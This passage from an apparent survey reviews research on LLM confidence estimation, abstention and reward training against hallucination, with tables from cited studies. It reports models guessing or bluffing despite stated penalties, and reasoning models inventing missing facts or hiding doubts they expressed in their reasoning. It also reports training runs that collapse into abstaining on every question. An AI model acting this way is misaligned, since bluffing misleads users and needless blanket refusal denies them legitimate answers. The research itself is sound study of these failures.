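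The score that takes the least compute comes from token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a developer can combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a score. One difficulty is that two wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. Another is that developers can't always get the probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic has never exposed them for its Claude models, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI offered none for GPT-5 and offered them only in some configurations for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

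Measuring agreement between samples needs no such access. The developer asks the same question many times and measures how often the most common answer appears. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong, so high agreement can reflect a repeated misconception as well as knowledge. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent. Both models date from 2025, though an exploratory check on three newer Claude models suggested the same pattern.

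Step-by-step reasoning doesn't fix this. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly better without reasoning (AUROC 0.893) than with it (0.830) for 32-billion-parameter models on out-of-domain questions, though the advantage held on only three of five datasets. The paper also derives a maximum AUROC for any score computed from the model's own output. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, so that it gets 70% right. A seventh of its correct answers are lucky guesses. No such score can distinguish these from wrong guesses, so the best possible AUROC is about 0.93.

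A third approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses average AUROC to compare stated confidence with agreement in three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks.

| Score | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
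| Agreement among eight | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, two samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined, eight samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining both scores with two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight. This is useful because each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another full chain of reasoning. The weaker results outside mathematics matter for oversight because programs can check answers less often there.

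Stated confidence has improved in newer models. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that said "76%" every time would have a worse score of about 0.18, so Opus 4.6's stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.069, half that of Claude Opus 4.5. But a newer model isn't necessarily well calibrated; Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a calibration error of 0.344.

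The remaining option is a probe, a small network that developers train to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. This requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Unlike agreement, a probe can give an estimate before the model finishes, or even starts, its answer.

### Stopping partway through an answer

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe to decide after every token whether the model should carry on. They add an "abstain" action, which ends the answer immediately, to the model's usual choice of next token. The rewards follow the previous section's 1, t, 0 scoring, with a fixed reward r for abstaining in place of t, but the model can now abstain at any point in its reasoning. The reward r represents the usefulness of the fallback, such as passing the question to a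 person.

The decision depends on the value of the text so far, meaning the probability that the model will end with a correct answer if it continues from there. When the value falls below r, the system abstains. Suppose r = 0.5 and the value is 0.7 after the model reads the problem, 0.6 after it sets up an equation and 0.35 after it makes an algebra slip. The system stops there and collects 0.5, where continuing would have earned 0.35 on average. Raising r makes it stop sooner and more often. (The paper says at one point that a lower r gives higher accuracy on the answered questions, but its own rule and measurements go the other way.)

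If the values are exact, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing or than deciding from the prompt alone, but it can do worse than waiting. Suppose the value is 0.45, and the next step will reveal either a promising route (value 0.9) or a dead end (value 0), each equally likely. Stopping now earns 0.5. Taking one more step and then deciding earns 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, or 0.7 on average. Davidov and colleagues include this lost benefit of waiting when they compare the rule with rules that decide at one fixed position. Their proof that the rule is the best possible applies only when the underlying model already answers as well as any model could.

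In practice the system has to estimate the values. The researchers had each model write full solutions, marked each solution right or wrong, and trained a two-layer network to predict that mark from the model's activations at each token. Every token in a solution shared the same mark, so nobody had to grade intermediate steps.

The tests used two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 answered 16% correctly when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative that decided whether to answer based on the prompt or at a fixed position. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, while the best alternative reached 75%. On the easier GSM8K school problems, where both models started near 88%, accuracy reached 92% when the method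 abstained on 10% of problems and 99% when it abstained on 90%.

Those figures come with much lower coverage. Phi-3 would get about 160 of 1,000 competition problems right if it answered them all. At 90% abstention, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, so the system discards about 96 correct answers.

Deciding whether to answer from the prompt alone saves the most computation, because the model writes nothing for a question it declines. The stopping rule kept 63–86% of that saving at 10% abstention and 92–95% at 90%. On average it stopped in the first half of the solution, and within the first 15% at 90% abstention. A probe trained on either mathematics set also worked on the other, with a modest loss in one direction. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the results don't show how well the probe would work on the much longer reasoning of current systems.

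The method suits a limit on the model's own computation because the value is the chance of finishing correctly within the maximum length. If the system allows 4,000 tokens and a solution needs 10,000, that chance is close to zero even if the model's approach is sound, and a good probe would detect this early. However, the reward does not depend on how many tokens the model uses. Abstaining earns the same r after ten tokens as after 3,000, so the method saves computation only as a by-product of giving up on likely errors. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r vary with the state of the answer, since a nearly finished solution can be worth completing even at moderate confidence.

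### Confidence does not measure the cost of checking

Like the error penalty, every selection function described so far depends on how likely an answer is to be right, not on how long the code reviewer would need to confirm it. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a 4,000-line change is safe, which would take her 40 hours to confirm. It is only 60% sure that a certain input crashes the program, which she could check in a minute by running it. With a threshold of 0.9, the system releases the first answer and withholds the second, even though the second is the only one she could check in the one hour she has.

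An AI can't reliably estimate how hard an answer is to check from the effort it spent producing it. Finding an input that crashes a program may take a long search, but running that input may take only a minute, while the claim that no input crashes the program is easy to write and much harder to check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, and an AI fact-checker spent more than 20 cents checking it, by the benchmark's estimate. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the average checking cost, and an article's length is a poor guide to how many searches it will need.

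Very little research predicts how much effort it would take to confirm a particular answer. The closest work concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests by AI agents and tried to identify, at submission, the 20% that would draw the most reviews and comments. Using features such as the size of the change and the types of file, their model reached an AUROC of 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on projects it had not seen. Using size alone gave 0.93 on later pull requests but only 0.65 on unseen projects.

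Predicting the amount of effort is harder than picking out the most demanding cases. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection and included human contributions. Its models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in the time until a change was merged. Much of the rest probably depends on things like reviewers' availability and each project's practices.

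Both studies measure how much attention reviewers gave, which can differ greatly from how much they needed to give. A change that nobody could check properly would count as easy to check if a tired reviewer approved it after a quick look.

Research on verification under a limited budget mostly treats the cost of checking as known. Hajihashemi and Shen's *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) presents a system that learns which of several cheap checkers to use for each answer and when to consult an expensive one. Each checker costs the same for every question, and the expensive one is always correct, so no question in their model is over-budget. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measures human effort as the number of candidate solutions experts must review for each valid one they keep. If a filter passes 20 candidates and 5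 are valid, the effort is 4 reviews per valid solution, regardless of how long each review takes.

A developer could train a model to predict how long a question will take to check, using records of how long reviewers took to reach a firm conclusion. The records would be least informative about the questions that take longest. When a reviewer gives up after an hour, her log shows only that the check would have taken more than an hour, which could mean 70 minutes or 40 hours.

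## What models do when told the penalty for errors

The easiest way to apply an error penalty is to state it in the prompt. This takes a sentence or two and requires no retraining or separate component to filter the model's answers. Researchers have tested this on models released between 2024 and early 2026. Some models changed their behaviour a great deal and others not at all. Even those that changed mostly answered more often than the stated rule justified.

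### Four frontier models on short factual questions

Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions first with no scoring rule in the prompt, then under each of four stated rules. These rules gave credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors, and were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the results are better for comparing a model with itself than for ranking the four.

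They also tried a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, and then the same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. (At λ = 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model picks the better of the two answers instead.)

The table gives the results for λ = 1. At this setting, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rates can be calculated from the published scores.

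| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score at λ = 1, no rule stated | Score with the rule stated | Score with the rule and the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score. Grok 4's score rose most, as it had almost never abstained without the rule. The models also abstained more at higher thresholds. Together, these results are good evidence that these models used the information.

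Although they were told the penalty for errors, all four models scored below zero at λ = 3 and λ = 9 without the consistency check, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were correct at λ = 3, and fewer than 90% at λ = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model could get the same scores by estimating its chances accurately and then failing to apply the threshold.

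The consistency check improved every model's score at every stated penalty. Without a stated rule, it cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% of questions, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The check also takes a lot of computation, because it needs two full answers and a comparison for every question.

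Models can also respond strongly to the opposite instruction. When GPT-5-mini was told that guessing carried no penalty, it nearly stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If the answers it was already giving stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the added answers were right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

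### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found a much weaker response in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", deducted 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error, and told the model to maximise its expected reward. A control version allowed abstention without mentioning points. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), MedQA (1,273 medical exam questions) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions).

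On MedQA no model abstained even once, in about 70,000 responses. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At λ = 25, a model that answers everything and is wrong 6% of the time averages −0.56 points, and one that is wrong 36% of the time averages −8.36. (A caption in the paper puts every model below zero from λ = 5 onwards, but the model with 6% errors would still earn 0.64 there.)

Abstention on GSM8K also stayed near zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the models got 85–96% of these problems right. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones should answer everything until the penalty λ reaches about 5.7 if it is right 85% of the time, or 24 if it is right 96% of the time. Answering everything was therefore clearly the wrong policy only at penalties of 25 and 100.

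Some of the errors on GSM8K may also have been impossible to foresee. In one problem, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary rose by 40% over the next four years. The task was to find their combined salary at that point. Facing a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem didn't state Lylah's raise and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then answered $99,076.92 anyway, which the grader marked wrong. That figure is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, so the fault may lie with the problem or its answer key. Mohamadi and colleagues present the case as a model overriding its own doubts. That description is accurate, but better self-knowledge would not necessarily have allowed the model to predict the grade.

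GPQA was much harder for these models, with accuracy between 24% and 74%, and several of them abstained more often on it as the penalty rose. GPT-4o's abstention rate went from 4.9% in the control to 20.8% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-V3's went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases were far too small. At λ = 100 a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-4o still answered almost four questions in five. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning did no better than the rest, and some were among the least responsive to the penalty.

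### Why the two experiments disagree

Mohamadi and colleagues cite difficulty as an important influence on abstention. This fits most of the results: models abstained more under higher stakes on SimpleQA and GPQA, where they made many mistakes, and hardly abstained at all on GSM8K. It doesn't fit the results on MedQA, where at least one model got 36% of the questions wrong and never abstained, while Gemini 3 Pro responded to the stated rule on a test where it was wrong only 28% of the time.

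Differences between generations of models probably explain part of the rest. Most of the 11 models in the penalty sweep were older than the four in the Nature trial, and a developer can evidently make large changes from one release to the next in how often its models decline to answer. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-5-mini within a few months of each other in 2025. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question, while GPT-5-mini declined most of them.

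The wording may matter too. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, while Mohamadi and colleagues threatened a deduction for errors. The two rules are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected score, but a model might respond to them differently. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* by changing the points announced to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure topics. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess, which showed how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

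If a model gets α points for a correct answer, loses β for an error and gets γ for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (β + γ)/(α + β). The table shows this threshold alongside the measured results.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold for answering | Errors withheld | Correct answers given | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
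| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger should have raised the model's confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99%, but it changed almost nothing. Making the reward for abstaining a hundred times larger had a big effect, though still too small. Abstaining was then worth 40 points and an answer at most 1, so the model should always have abstained, but it still gave two-thirds of the answers it had right. The model seems to react in a general way to how attractive the prompt makes abstaining sound, more than it calculates which choice would score higher.

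This would help explain why the four models offered credit for abstaining responded more than the 11 told they would lose points for errors. But models performed similarly when Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with stated error penalties in place of abstention credit, which is some evidence against this explanation. The payoff experiment also used only one model and one set of questions. None of the three papers varies difficulty, model generation and wording separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

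### How far a better prompt can go

The full I-CALM prompt asks the model for a confidence score, states the payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The table compares this prompt with a plain request for an answer. The last column shows the result of ordinary selective prediction, which ranks the model's answers by stated confidence and releases the same number of them.

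| Model | Coverage with I-CALM | Error rate among answers, plain prompt | With I-CALM | Ranking by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53.3% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44.4% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

All three models gave a smaller share of wrong answers under the full prompt, but its advantage over a simple confidence ranking was less consistent. Zong and colleagues measured how well abstentions target errors by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of correct answers given, then subtracting 1. They report that the full prompt improved on the ranking by an average of 28.7% on this measure. Its score was about 8% lower than the ranking's for GPT-5 mini, 16% higher for Gemini and 78% higher for Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

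A shorter instruction, to say "I don't know" when uncertain, had erratic effects. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 29%, while Llama answered 0.2%. The longer prompt avoided such collapses, and removing its parts one at a time from GPT-5 mini's version shows how:

- Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and the error rate among answers from 36% to 43%.
- Without the confidence score, coverage fell to 25%. The error rate fell too, to 26%, but the model withheld many more answers that it had right.
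- Without the principles, coverage was 68% and the error rate 42%.

Removing the principles, which don't mention points or thresholds, affected the error rate almost as much as removing the payoffs. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles improved the targeting of abstentions more than adding the reward for abstaining did. A developer who wants fewer bluffs may therefore get as much from describing responsible behaviour as from stating payoffs. Zong and colleagues found the same general pattern on two other sets of factual questions. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, abstentions were better targeted at errors with the full prompt than with the versions that had payoffs but no principles.

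Even so, none of the three models in the main comparison followed the announced rule. All three would have scored higher by always abstaining, which would have earned 0.4 points per question. The answers GPT-5 mini chose to give averaged 0.29 points, Gemini's averaged 0.36 and Llama's averaged −0.03. The four frontier models would also have scored higher by never answering at λ = 3 (the I-CALM payoffs are equivalent to λ = 2.3). The prompt made the models better at choosing which answers to withhold, but they still withheld too few.

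### What counts as a hallucination

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Kalai and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Zong and colleagues report them mainly as a share of the questions the model answered. A third option is to count them as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Some developers combine correct and wrong answers into one figure. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which is the rule λ = 1.

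The first three measures give quite different impressions of the same SimpleQA results.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

GPT-5-mini has a hallucination rate of 21%, 25% or 57%, depending on the definition. The 57% figure matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer the model has given. Someone choosing a model for questions it often can't answer may care more about the 25% figure, which measures how often it guesses instead of abstaining. A model can score perfectly on the first and third measures by never answering, so neither is very informative without the model's coverage.

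### Questions without an answer

Every question in the tests above had a correct answer that the model might know. A question that nobody could answer from the information given is a harder test of restraint. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out.

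Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. They did not tell the models of any penalty for errors. Some of the unanswerable questions lack necessary details, some rest on a false premise, and others are about things nobody knows, matters of opinion or events too recent for the model. For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

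Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did no better. Average abstention on the unanswerable questions barely changed between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

The best-known finding is that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. When a question lacked information, they often made it up and then solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 at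 different effort settings were mixed.

Two pairs of models are limited evidence about reasoning training in general. Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides more direct evidence about RLVR because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The stages that taught the model to follow instructions and satisfy users mostly increased abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The final RLVR stage then reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness makes models worse at handling uncertainty. The scoring argument implies the same effect for training with λ = 0, where an abstention never earns more than a guess.

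The models often seemed to notice the problem, expressing doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly. But counting these doubts as abstentions isn't a fix. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, particularly for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to keep second-guessing itself.

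Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt described the kinds of question they should decline, and they did not refuse many more answerable questions. The researchers consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it enables models to reason about uncertainty.

Later models show that reasoning training and frequent abstention can go together. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, declined to answer most SimpleQA questions without being told to abstain. But SimpleQA tests for gaps in a model's knowledge rather than defects in the question, so its results don't show whether newer models have stopped inventing a dog's weight.

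AbstentionBench also gives equal credit to very different replies. "I don't know", a warning that the answer is uncertain, and a request for the dog's weight all count as abstentions, though the owner learns what to do next only from the request.

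## Training models with a reward for abstaining

Stating a penalty in the prompt doesn't undo training that usually rewarded guessing. After their prompting experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues changed the training reward itself, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They keep the usual RLVR procedure but tell the model that it may abstain, and they score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ.

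Their main experiment uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each of five, six or seven inhabitants makes a statement, and the model has to work out which of them are knights. One round of training has five steps:

1. A program draws 256 puzzles and adds an instruction that permits "I don't know" as an answer.
2. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes eight separate responses to each puzzle, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.
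3. The program extracts the final answer from each response. It compares a list of identities with the solution and counts "I don't know" as an abstention. If it finds no readable answer, often because the response hit the token limit, it records a format error.
4. The program gives each response its reward. A format error costs 1.5λ, so running past the limit is worse than answering wrongly.
5. Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, updates the model.

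After 312 rounds, the model has been trained on about 80,000 puzzles, once each. The researchers repeated the whole run for penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, producing six separate models.

### How eight responses move the model

Suppose the eight responses to one puzzle contain four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. The table shows how strongly the update pushes each kind of response up or down.

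| Penalty λ | Average reward | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.75 | +1.75 | −4.25 | +0.75 |
| 10 | −2 | +3 | −8 | +2 |

The same eight responses discourage abstaining at λ = 1 and encourage it at λ = 5. If the group has n_c correct and n_w wrong answers, the push on each abstention is (λn_w − n_c)/8. This is positive when the success rate among the attempts, n_c/(n_c + n_w), is below λ/(1 + λ). The update therefore compares the model's own success rate on that puzzle with the threshold t, without measuring its confidence. Here the model got two-thirds of its attempts right, so the push changes sign at λ = 2.

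This mechanism fails at both extremes. If all eight responses are abstentions, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. If none are abstentions, the update has no abstention to reinforce. Eight responses are also a small sample for a high threshold. A group with at least one abstention and one error can contain at most six correct answers, so when λ is above 6, a single error is enough to push the model towards abstaining. Only the average over many groups can show whether the model succeeds 85% or 95% of the time.

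### Results on the puzzles

With λ = 0, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues report that penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%, although their figures for λ = 1 (77.5% correct and 19.5% abstentions) imply that 3% were wrong. Accuracy on the puzzles the model answered rose from 84% at λ = 0 to 95% at λ = 1 and above 99% at λ = 10.

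The penalised models abstained on roughly 5–15% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, without seeing the difficulty labels. Response length probably explains some of that gap. The model was also told to abstain if it couldn't reach a clear answer within about 4,000 tokens, and before training about 90% of its responses to hard puzzles hit that limit, against 25% for easy ones. Since a truncated response incurs a penalty of 1.5λ, the model had an incentive to abstain on long problems even when its reasoning was sound. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% cited time or effort, for example "This is taking too long." These abstentions resemble over-budget reports, except that the budget is for the model's own computation, not the overseer's.

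At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around round 80 and then fell back to 10% by round 300, while on hard puzzles it stayed above 95%. The remaining 3% of answers on easy puzzles may explain the recovery. If they were spread evenly, about 22% of groups would contain at least one, and every correct answer in such a group pushes the model back towards answering.

### When a model abstains on everything

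The model trained at λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns 0 points. The model trained at λ = 10 averages 0.56 points per puzzle even when scored with the harsher λ = 20 penalty. Both started from the same base model, so training at λ = 20 evidently failed to find a better policy that the model could have learned.

Almost total abstention can also be correct. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and at λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6% of them. At that setting, answering gains points on average only when the model has more than a 91% chance of being right. The model trained at λ = 5 answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so its answers would have lost points at λ = 10.

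Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a similar dependence on ability. They gave models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and a varying reward for abstaining. At an abstention reward of 0.3, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 65% likely to be right. With that reward, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on every MedMCQA question, though it had got 47% right when it had to answer them all. Qwen3-4B, which had got 67.5% right when it had to answer, abstained on 41%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The test sets held only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

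On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Before applying the reward, they then tried training it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, that model abstained on 39% of problems but solved only 35%, while the model without this preparation solved 66% and got 34% wrong.

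*Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses collapse theoretically. It argues that, besides the reward signal going missing, a common safeguard can stop working, namely a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a collapse under a different algorithm, plain policy gradient, which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to abstain on its entire training set. The paper's own method avoided this, and the final model solved 21% of problems and declined 58%.

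### What fewer errors cost in mathematics

In the second Reinforced Hesitation experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition set. The results come from 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems. The researchers also used these problems to choose which version of each model to keep, so the figures may be slightly too favourable.

| Training penalty λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy among answers |
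|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. In the last step, from λ = 5 to λ = 10, the model gave up far more correct answers for each error it avoided, about 7.6. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is ten points, but not if it is five.

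To see whether the abstentions fell on the right problems, the researchers gave those problems to the model that always answers. It solved 34% of the ones the λ = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88.5% overall, so those abstentions were well aimed. Of the problems the λ = 10 model declined, it solved 75%. Declining them was still better than letting that model answer at λ = 10, because 75% is below the 91% threshold, but a user loses many correct answers. (A developer can recover some of them by passing declined problems to a model trained with a lower penalty.)

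Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained at a constant λ = 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the single model. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is the same as under a constant penalty of 3.6, so training can produce a model that never learns to use the stated penalty.

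Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* when they drew the threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate barely changed with t, and even at t = 0 it declined so many problems that it was often less accurate than a model trained the ordinary way. Drawing t uniformly probably made this worse. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, and its average over a uniform t is infinite, so always abstaining is the safest policy for a model that ignores the prompt.

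*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports more encouraging results for a single adjustable model. As the model's abstention setting increased from 0.2 to 0.8, its abstention F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677 on AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions from the previous section. F1 combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of questions warranting abstention on which it abstained.

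### Fixed rewards and rewards that vary by question

Several other methods change the size of the reward for abstaining. They use different data, graders and settings, so their gains can't be ranked. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes the same point about its own results and TruthRL's.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, a group of responses containing only wrong answers and abstentions gets identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *TruthRL* by giving abstentions a reward of 0, which is the λ = 1 rule with its threshold of 50%. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied it with retrieved documents.

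| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-valued reward made half as many errors as the one trained with the two-valued reward, but its share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points lower. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

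Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and concluded that 0 worked best. But they compared the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, the same rule they had used to train the model with a reward of 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 per hundred questions and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best training reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user.

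Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TIAR* that TruthRL's threshold stays at 50% however hard the question is. They propose an abstention reward of 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the success rate among the attempts in the group. Abstaining then earns 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

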